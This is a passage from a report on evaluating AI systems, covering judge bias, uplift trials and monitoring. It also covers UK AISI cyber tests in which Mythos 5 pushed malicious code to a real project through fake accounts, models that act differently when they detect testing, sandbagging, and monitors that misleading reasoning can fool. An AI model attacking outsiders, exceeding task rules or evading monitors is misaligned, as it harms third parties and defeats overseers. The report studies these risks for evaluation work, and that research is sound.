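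Several studies compare experts with each other and with judges. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts and a panel of three models each checked 4,052 rubric items. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives figures for HealthBench, a large test of health advice.

| Work graded | Source | Agreement between experts | Agreement between judge and experts |
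|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | Patwardhan and colleagues | 71% | 66% |
| Law and finance | Akyürek and colleagues | *κ* = 0.59 | *κ* = 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Financial reports | *FinResearchBench II* | 81% (*κ* = 0.62) | 85% (*κ* = 0.69) |
| Health advice | Borgohain and Mariathas | 55% to 75% | 55% to 75% |

In these fields a good judge agrees with an expert about as often as another expert does, but it may still be less accurate than an expert. A judge that always gave the majority opinion would agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other, and it would repeat any mistake that most of them make. A judge's errors may also all favour the same system, whereas the errors of many different experts partly cancel out.

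Rankings of models are more stable than individual grades. The judge in *LexRubric* agreed with experts on 79% of rubric items, but it ranked 90% of model pairs in the same order as the experts. Other judges agreed with it on about 99% of pairs, though many of those pairs matched a strong model with a very weak one. Judges agree less on close comparisons. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) planted errors in medical answers and had three strong models grade the original and altered versions separately. Any two judges agreed on which version was better, or that the two tied, only 51% to 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether there was a tie.

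### Biases and the standard checks

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) describes a test in which four judges each saw 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the steadiest judge and 53% for the least steady. Other recent judges do much better on other tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports an average position bias of 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5, on a scale where 0 means none. An insurer can't assume its own judge has so little position bias, particularly if the summaries being compared are close in quality.

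*Reliability without Validity* reports that length bias has shrunk roughly tenfold since 2023, although that result comes from a single kind of comparison. The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred answers padded with filler, by 0.24 to 0.44 on the study's scale, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12) and GPT-4o was almost neutral. All of them correctly preferred a longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete.

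A judge's preference for similar models is harder to remove. Every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Clear criteria don't eliminate it either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured twelve judges' bias towards their own answers on instructions that a program can check, using a ratio where 1 means no bias. GPT-5 scored 1.66, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.35, and the others ranged from 1.01 to 1.20. Patwardhan and colleagues' grader, built on GPT-5, also agreed less well with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that work similarly to them. But *CAREBench*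 (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model family.

Evaluators have three standard checks:

- **Swap the order.** The judge sees each pair both ways round, and a win counts only if it survives the swap. This has a cost: on pairs designed to fool judges, swapping lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points in *Judging the Judges*.
- **Use several judges.** In *FinResearchBench II*, the panel split on 616 items, and the analysts also split on 60% of those. An insurer could therefore send split decisions to its handlers. It should add a random sample of unanimous ones, because judges can all make the same mistake.
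- **Have people grade a sample.** The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Without this check, the evaluator can't know how often the judge is wrong.

### What judge errors do to a score

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers (its sensitivity, *q*₁) and rejects 80% of bad ones (its specificity, *q*₀). For a system that is right with frequency *θ*, the judge will report

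*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

If a judge accepts 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a system that is right 60% of the time gets a measured score of 65%, with 57 points from good answers and 8 from bad ones. A system that is right 70% of the time gets 72.5%. The measured gap between the two systems is 7.5 points, while the real gap is 10.

If the judge is biased toward the weaker system's style and rejects only 60% of its bad answers, that system's score rises to 57% + 16% = 73%, and the order reverses. Grading more answers would only make the wrong order look more certain.

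Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used for screening tests since 1978:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For the reported 65%, this gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75 = 60%, the true rate. To use the formula, the evaluator needs a set of answers that experts and the judge have both graded. The evaluator then estimates *q*₁ from the answers the experts accept and *q*₀ from those they reject.

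The set must include answers from each system in the comparison. If the evaluator applies the usual 80% specificity to the system whose style the judge favors, that system's corrected score is 70.7%, which still puts it ahead of the better system's 70%. With the correct specificity of 60%, its score is (0.73 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55 = 60%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The case is extreme because this judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, but the raw scores would not have revealed the problem.

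Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts with the experts' own grades:

*θ* = *Y* + *λ*(*p* − *p*ₛ)

*Y* is the share of a random sample that the experts accept, *p*ₛ is the share of the same sample that the judge accepts, and *p* is the share of all the answers that the judge accepts. The weight *λ* is smaller for a poor judge. Suppose the insurer's handlers grade 200 summaries and the judge grades 2,000 others, with the 95% and 80% rates above and a system that is right 60% of the time. The handlers' grades alone have a margin of error of 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues' formula reduces it to about 6.3. PPI++ reduces it to about 4.6, the same margin the handlers would get by grading about 430 summaries themselves. On Chatbot Arena data, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough for their formula to improve on the human grades alone.

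Rare failures are a bigger problem. If 1% of the insurer's 50,000 summaries omit an injury, the same judge would reject about 2,900 a year, of which only 400 would actually omit one. A random sample of 200 would contain about two bad summaries, far too few to estimate *q*₀. Lee and colleagues' formula allows the graded set to contain a higher share of bad answers than real use does, so the insurer could deliberately delete an injury from some summaries and add those to the set. This works only if the judge is no better at spotting deliberate deletions than natural omissions.

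### Wrong answer keys

All of this assumes that the human grades are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if they aren't, the estimates of *q*₀ and *q*₁ describe how well the judge agrees with the graders, even when the graders are wrong.

Published tests can also mark correct answers wrong. In its comment to NIST, Princeton reports grading errors in τ-bench, the customer-service test. An agent that confidently solved a task lost the point if the answer key was wrong, so it looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

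Errors in an answer key lower the scores of the best systems most. Suppose a tenth of the key's answers are wrong, and no system ever gives one of those wrong answers. A system that is right 95% of the time then scores 85.5%, and about two-thirds of the answers marked wrong are in fact correct. For a system that is right half the time, that share is only 9%. The insurer's key comes from old claims decisions, some of which were mistaken. Senior handlers should recheck the cases in which a strong system disagrees with the key, along with a sample of those in which it agrees, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise the system's score but never lower it.

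### When experts disagree

Sometimes there is no agreed answer to put in the answer key. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on HealthBench and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in grades, so harsh or lenient graders were not the main cause. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the particular case and chance accounted for the remaining 81.8%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 points.

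Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. An evaluator can therefore prevent some disputes by giving graders the full file and a clear question, though the gain would be modest because these flaws explained only about 3% of the variation. Where experts still disagree, the evaluator can report what share of them accepted each answer. If three of five analysts accept an assessment, marking it "correct" hides the fact that the other two didn't.

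### When the truth comes years later

The agency can check today whether a summary matches the reports, but it must wait to learn whether a forecast was right. Evaluators can score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of a coup scores 0.09 if the coup happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower averages are better. Evaluators need many forecasts because one outcome proves little. If an assistant rates 50 events at 70%, about 35 should happen, but luck alone could put the number anywhere from 29 to 41.

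Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, wait just as long. Claims on a liability policy can arrive years after the sale, by which time the insurer may have replaced the model several times.

The agency and the insurer could both test the model on old cases with known outcomes. For the agency, the model's training data may include those outcomes, so only events after that data ends make a fair test. The insurer's files are private, but they contain no outcomes for applicants it turned away, so they can't show whether the model would have been right to accept any of them. The insurer can also look at early signs, such as first-year claims, and use old policies to check how well those signs predicted final losses. Meanwhile, experts can grade the reasoning, for instance whether an assessment separates evidence from inference, though a well-argued forecast may still be wrong.

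Simulation is another way to get a known answer. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, reused a 2016 contest in which statisticians estimated the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew every true effect. ChatGPT Codex 5.2, now an older model, wrote 20 programs for the task. Three didn't run, eight did about as well as the contest's middling entries, and two made errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. These errors came from subtle mistakes in method that someone reading the programs might well have missed. An insurer could simulate policies and claims in the same way, but the test would be only as realistic as its assumptions about who makes claims and why.

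## The system tested and the system in use

Even a fair grade describes only the system that was tested, and a buyer rarely uses exactly that system. The evaluator may have given the model different software, more working time or fewer safeguards than it will have in daily use. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and the system may change after the test.

### How hard the evaluator tries

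Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to get the best performance from a model. It can include writing clearer instructions, improving the scaffold, or allowing more attempts or computing time. The insurer needs only as much elicitation as it will pay for in daily work, but someone testing whether a model is dangerous has to allow for a determined user who might spend months improving the scaffold.

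A failed attempt therefore means different things to a buyer and an examiner. If the assistant leaves an injury out of a summary, the insurer has learned about a flaw in the product it would use, even if a better prompt would have prevented the omission. But an examiner who sees a model fail to break into a test network can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or whether the test gave it poor tools or too little time.

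Time alone can decide the result. UK AISI built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If UK AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the same model would have scored 0%, and a limit of 15.4 hours would have given it about 50%. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its median was 42.6 hours, so a 42-hour limit would have left it with five successes at most. (These figures assume that the models would have worked in the same way under a deadline.)

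An estimate of what models can do therefore needs to state the token limit. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a figure from UK AISI, which measures cybersecurity tasks by how long they take human experts. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, given a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

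A buyer has to watch for the opposite problem, a score that took more computing than the buyer will pay for. Suppose a vendor got its advertised score by having its model write five summaries of each file and a second model pick the best. If each summary costs $0.40, the insurer would have to spend at least $100,000 a year on its 50,000 files to match that score, instead of $20,000 for one summary per file.

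### A network test with the safeguards off

UK AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy test network, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier test networks and, unlike them, no weak path planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The one incomplete run, by GPT-6 Astra, stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

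These results are strong evidence that the two models can get through a fairly well secured network without human help, by a route that nobody deliberately left open for them. The simple Bayesian method described earlier puts GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network above about 75%. But 12 runs on one network are weak evidence about other networks, just as 300 runs on one claims file are weak evidence about the next file. The results also show rapid progress. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier UK AISI network, called The Last Ones, only in April 2026. AISI reported at the time that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the task, which would take people an estimated 20 hours.

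Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three differences between the Zero Energy test and an attack on a real company with the public version of the model. First, UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test does not measure how often the public version would refuse or be stopped by its filters.

Second, nobody was defending the network. A real security team might notice an intruder, and a typical run of 15 hours or more would give it time to respond. AISI had said that its earlier networks also lacked any penalty for setting off alerts, so a careless attack could score as well as a stealthy one. Zero Energy does not show whether either model could have gone unnoticed.

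The third condition came from a setup error, which gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI intended. They might have succeeded without the extra access, but only repeating the test could show that. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error doesn't explain why the newer models did so much better.

UK AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. The results are direct evidence of this second ability, though they would be stronger evidence with defenders present and without the head start. They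 can't establish the first, because the test used only one simulated network.

Buyers need to test the system with every safeguard on. The intelligence agency's reports may describe bombs and poisons, and a filter that blocks such a report could hide a warning that the unfiltered model would have summarised well. Buyers also need to test on real material. The British government has done this for cyber defence by using leading models to search its departments' public code for unknown weaknesses. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), which describes the project, warns that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

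### A test that reached real people

Permissive test conditions can also bring out behaviour that the evaluator wasn't looking for. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total across seven models, with safeguards turned off and internet access allowed. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took action against people or organisations outside the test. Nine came from the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one came from the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

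The test itself was partly to blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they belonged to the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether it attacked because it believed they were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They replayed the incident without internet access and edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section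 headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models the researchers compared showed the same mismatch, though for some it nearly disappeared when they asked instead whether the maintainer was real. A buyer therefore can't test an agent by asking it about the rules. An agent that settles claims may correctly answer that it must not pay without a repair estimate, and then pay without one in the middle of a long task.

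Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish it from simulation awareness, which is recognizing that the surroundings are artificial. The two can distort results in opposite directions. A model that classifies its targets as fake may attack more readily than it would in real use, while a model that detects signs that its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual.

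The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks, between two and five times each, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also searched the models' written reasoning for statements that the results from their tools were fabricated, as they in fact were:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
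|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model nearly always recognised that it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because the attacks broke the rules of the task whether or not the model thought the situation was real, and because in July Mythos 5 had called real people simulated. They also cite an OpenAI finding that models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal use.

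Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low for a different reason. The model wrote such long reasoning that, before the test was due to end, 153 of its 200 runs had reached the limit on how much text it could handle. This limit may have made the model look safer, much as a five-hour limit would have done on Zero Energy.

The low rates at the bottom of the table raise the opposite doubt. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, although the model identified that purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often and attacked much less. They may attack less because they have better values or because they are better at spotting this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which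 explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't confidently credit better alignment. Their evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, since awareness and conduct changed together.

Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether awareness of testing changes the behaviour of o3, an older OpenAI model, by editing its reasoning as it worked. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The rate moved in the expected direction both times, so disruption from the editing is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Awareness of testing reduced o3's covert misbehaviour but did not eliminate it.

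Reading a model's reasoning reveals its awareness of being tested only when the model states it. Anthropic found stated awareness in 0.8% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, but its analysis of the model's internal signals suggested unstated awareness in 6.5%. In May 2026, Apollo Research used these figures to argue that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings. With that access, evaluators could look for unstated awareness and suppress the signals linked to it, so that the model acts as if the situation were real. Anthropic suppressed these signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

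The case for examining a model's internals is strong, because ordinary queries alone would not have revealed the gap between 0.8% and 6.5%. Apollo Research goes further and says evaluators must assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this always affects the results. That is a precaution rather than a finding, and it comes from an organisation whose business is testing models for deception. Suppressing internal signals also creates another system that nobody will use. An evaluator would have to check that the change affected the model's awareness of being tested and not its judgement in general.

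Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is different from awareness, because a model that recognises a test may still do its best on it. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave. Awareness mainly threatens tests of misbehaviour, while sandbagging threatens tests of ability, because it could hide a dangerous one. The evidence for sandbagging is thinner than the evidence for awareness. Apollo Research says that evaluators have seen it on capability tests in older models, including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gives no rate for current models. Sandbagging also can't produce a false success, so it might explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures but not the 12 successes on Zero Energy.

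The insurer can make its tests hard to recognise by mixing closed files with new ones and sending them all through the live system in the same format. An examiner can't safely do the same when testing for cyberattacks, because the most realistic test reaches real targets. After the July incident, UK AISI stopped allowing internet access by default and began building finer controls on what an agent can reach. These changes make its tests safer but could also make them easier for a model to recognise.

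### Changes after the test

A model can change while its name stays the same. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Two equally capable versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that the newer version is more capable. But in 3 of 10 attempts it also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed, so it probably is more capable.

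The buyer also changes the system. If the insurer tells the assistant to write shorter summaries, it may omit more injuries. Handlers may come to rely on the summaries more than they did during the trial. The mix of files can change too. Suppose the assistant omits an injury from 0.5% of typed files and 4% of handwritten ones. If a fifth of files are handwritten, the overall rate is 1.2%, or 600 files a year. If a flood doubles the share of handwritten files, the rate rises to 1.9%, or 950 files a year, without any change in the model.

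The insurer can catch the effects of a new model or new instructions by rerunning a fixed set of closed files before the change goes live. That won't reveal a change in the incoming files or in how people use the summaries, which only monitoring can detect. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a CAISI report from March, distinguish six kinds of monitoring. The insurer might use them like this:

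| Kind of monitoring | What the insurer could record |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Omitted injuries in a sample of summaries that handlers check |
| Operations | Outages, response times and cost per file |
| Human factors | How often handlers open the full file or correct the summary |
| Security | Documents that contain hidden instructions to the model |
| Compliance | Whether the system stores medical notes longer than the law allows |
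| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of customers receive less for similar claims |

The CAISI report draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists the obstacles that practitioners and researchers named, but doesn't measure how often each one causes a failure. One of the most serious obstacles for the insurer is the lack of correct answers to compare the system's output with. Software can count outages, but someone has to read the whole file to discover that a summary omits an injury.

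Suppose handlers check 100 random summaries a month, and an update raises the omission rate from 1% to 3%. If the insurer investigates whenever a month's sample contains four or more omissions, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of normal months, but only a 35% chance each month of noticing the change. The insurer would take almost three months on average to notice, and in that time the assistant would leave injuries out of more than 200 additional files. If handlers checked 400 summaries a month and the insurer investigated at nine or more omissions, the chance of noticing each month would rise to about 85%.

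Rao and colleagues list cost and the shortage of qualified staff as separate obstacles. Pop-up surveys are cheaper, but one workshop participant warned that people ignore them unless they are unhappy. The insurer might therefore hear about slow or clumsy summaries but not about well-written ones with something missing. Drift is also hard to recognise without a baseline and an agreed threshold for action, so the insurer has to set both before deployment.

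Other obstacles come from the division of work between companies. The vendor may hold the record of what the model did, the insurer the claims files, and a cloud provider the record of outages, so nobody can easily trace one bad payment from start to finish. Privacy limits what these companies can share, because the logs contain customers' medical details. Vendors also release new features faster than customers can check them. The intelligence agency may run its assistant on a network with no outside connection. The vendor then can't see failures, and the agency has to monitor the assistant alone.

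The report also lists deceptive behaviour, since a model that detects monitoring might act differently under it. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor unintentionally. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed an incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. In July, unusual data leaving a test machine alerted UK AISI three days after the first unsanctioned actions. The institute is now adding monitors that can block such actions as they happen. An insurer whose agent pays claims could similarly check the payments themselves and hold any that lack a repair estimate, whatever reason the agent gives.

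## Trials that measure what people achieve with the model

Monitoring can show the insurer how its handlers perform with the assistant, but not how they would have performed on the same files without it. To find that out, the insurer needs an uplift trial, an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without a model.

When claims handlers use a model's summaries, a test of the model alone measures whether the summaries are accurate, and a satisfaction survey measures whether handlers like them. Neither measures whether handlers make the right decisions. A handler can like a summary that saves half an hour of reading and still pay the wrong amount or overlook an injury the summary mentions. Government examiners can also use trials of what people achieve with a model to find out whether it helps novices do something dangerous.

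### How to set one up

If handlers choose when to use the assistant, they may save it for simple files, which take less time anyway. The assistant would then seem to speed up the work even if it did nothing. To prevent this, a computer decides at random, for each incoming file, whether the handler gets a summary. With enough files, the two groups will be similar in length, difficulty and everything else, including features nobody recorded. The uplift is the average result with a summary minus the average result without one.

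The files without summaries form the comparison group. Handlers should work on them as they do now, with their existing search tools. If the insurer took those tools away, the assistant's measured benefit would include making up for their loss.

The insurer also has to choose an outcome. Minutes per file would be better than the number of summaries that handlers open, which is easy to record but measures only use. The share of payments that a senior handler would change on review, without knowing which files had summaries, would also be better. The insurer should name its main outcome in advance, because comparing 20 unrelated outcomes gives a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck.

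To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* between two averages, each group needs about

*n* = 16*s*²/*d*²

files, where *s* is the standard deviation of the outcome. If handling times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, detecting a saving of three minutes takes about 700 files per group. The insurer handles about 200 files per working day, so it would have enough in seven days. Errors take longer. Detecting a fall in wrong payments from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 files per group, or nearly five weeks' work, and senior handlers would have to review all 4,600 payments.

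Both figures rest on the assumption that the files are independent. If handlers learn from the summaries what to look for, they may also handle files without a summary better, in which case the trial would understate the uplift. The insurer could instead assign each handler to work always with the assistant or always without it. But the number of handlers would then limit the precision, and the insurer may have only a few dozen.

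### A trial of medical advice

A model can do very well alone and still provide no uplift. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. They chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario. Four others had listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the list.

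The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, or arms. Three arms used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as that of the National Health Service. Each arm produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without any participant:

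| Model | Right course of action, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants did much worse with the models than the models did alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If the chatbot users named one in a third of cases, the control group did so in about 47%.

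The transcripts suggest two reasons. Participants left relevant details out of their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and they mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Participants were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. The models made mistakes too. When two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

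Cheaper tests would not have predicted these results. The models usually passed a set of 236 exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on that scenario. The researchers also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did.

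Participants were reading about an illness rather than suffering from one, and the scenarios covered common conditions. The models are also old, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. A current model may generate better questions, which would help when a patient leaves out a symptom. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit.

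### What a better benchmark can fix

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used this trial to work out why performance fell from 95% to 34%. They write the gap between performance in use (*D*) and on the benchmark (*B*) as a sum,

*D* − *B* = Σ *Γ*ₐ,

in which each *Γ*ₐ is the change that appears when the evaluator drops one assumption *a* built into the benchmark. They dropped the assumptions one after another:

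| Conditions | Correct | Fall | Assumption dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description in one message | 95% | | |
| Patients' own wording in one message | 83% | 12 points | Patients describe a case as doctors do |
| Conversation over several messages | 64% | 19 points | One message can stand for a conversation |
| The patient decides | 34% | 30 points | The patient adopts the model's answer |

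The assumptions about wording and conversation, which Raman and colleagues call "task assumptions", together account for 31 points. An evaluator can check them by comparing the benchmark's conversations with real ones, and can correct them by building the benchmark from real conversations. That correction would have lowered the benchmark score from 95% to 64% without changing the model.

The remaining 30 points come from an "outcome assumption", an assumption about what happens after the model has answered. Even perfectly realistic conversations don't include the patient's decision, so someone has to observe people deciding. In the insurer's case, the task assumption is that the test files resemble incoming files, and the outcome assumption is that handlers act on the summary.

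Raman's group present these numbers as an illustration from one trial that may not generalise. The size of each step depends on the order in which the analyst drops the assumptions, and some assumptions don't clearly belong to either category. The 64% is also uncertain, because the models in the original trial mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations on average. Using that figure would split the gap into parts of about 26 and 35 points. With either figure, a better benchmark would leave about half the gap or more in place.

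Even the task assumptions are hard to fix, because a patient's second message depends on the model's first reply. Recorded conversations with one model therefore can't be reused to test the next. In this trial, simulated patients, the obvious substitute, were a poor guide to real ones.

### Health workers who liked the advice

In the medical trial, members of the public had to judge the model's suggestions without any training. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 trained health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. For each of 660 patient visits, a health worker examined the patient, drafted a care plan, read a language model's feedback on it, and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told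 which was which. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their choice of tests for 33%. They reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters. The physicians saw almost no difference. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points, from 38%. The most harmful plans also became slightly less common, but that change was statistically uncertain.

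According to the laboratory results, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests after the feedback (down 3.8 points) but more unnecessary tests for urinary tract infection (up 3.7) and anaemia (up 5.1). The share of patients who had one of these conditions but whose health worker ordered no test for it hardly changed. For anaemia, it went from 10.0% to 9.8%.

Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume that experienced claims handlers will filter out an assistant's bad suggestions.

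Every health worker saw the feedback for every patient, so this was not a randomised trial of AI. It compared two plans for the same patient, which removes differences between patients but not the effect of thinking again. A second look would normally improve a plan, which makes the small improvement less impressive.

The result also depended on who did the grading. Academic doctors who only read the notes for 59 selected patients found errors in 63% of the original plans, and that rate fell by 16 percentage points after the feedback. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw a fall of less than 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues leave open which group was right, because the academic doctors had more training and the physicians knew the patients. But an insurer whose experts grade only the paperwork could approve a plan that reads well and does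 little for the customer.

Health workers flagged a model error in only 0.5% of encounters, although 56% of them said in an exit survey that the model had made errors. They had to write an explanation for each error they flagged, which may have discouraged them from flagging more.

### Trials with programmers

Most of the recent productivity trials concern programmers, and their results conflict. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) notes that developers finished tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI in several randomised trials, but that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it in a later one. The evaluation organisation METR ran the later trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI.

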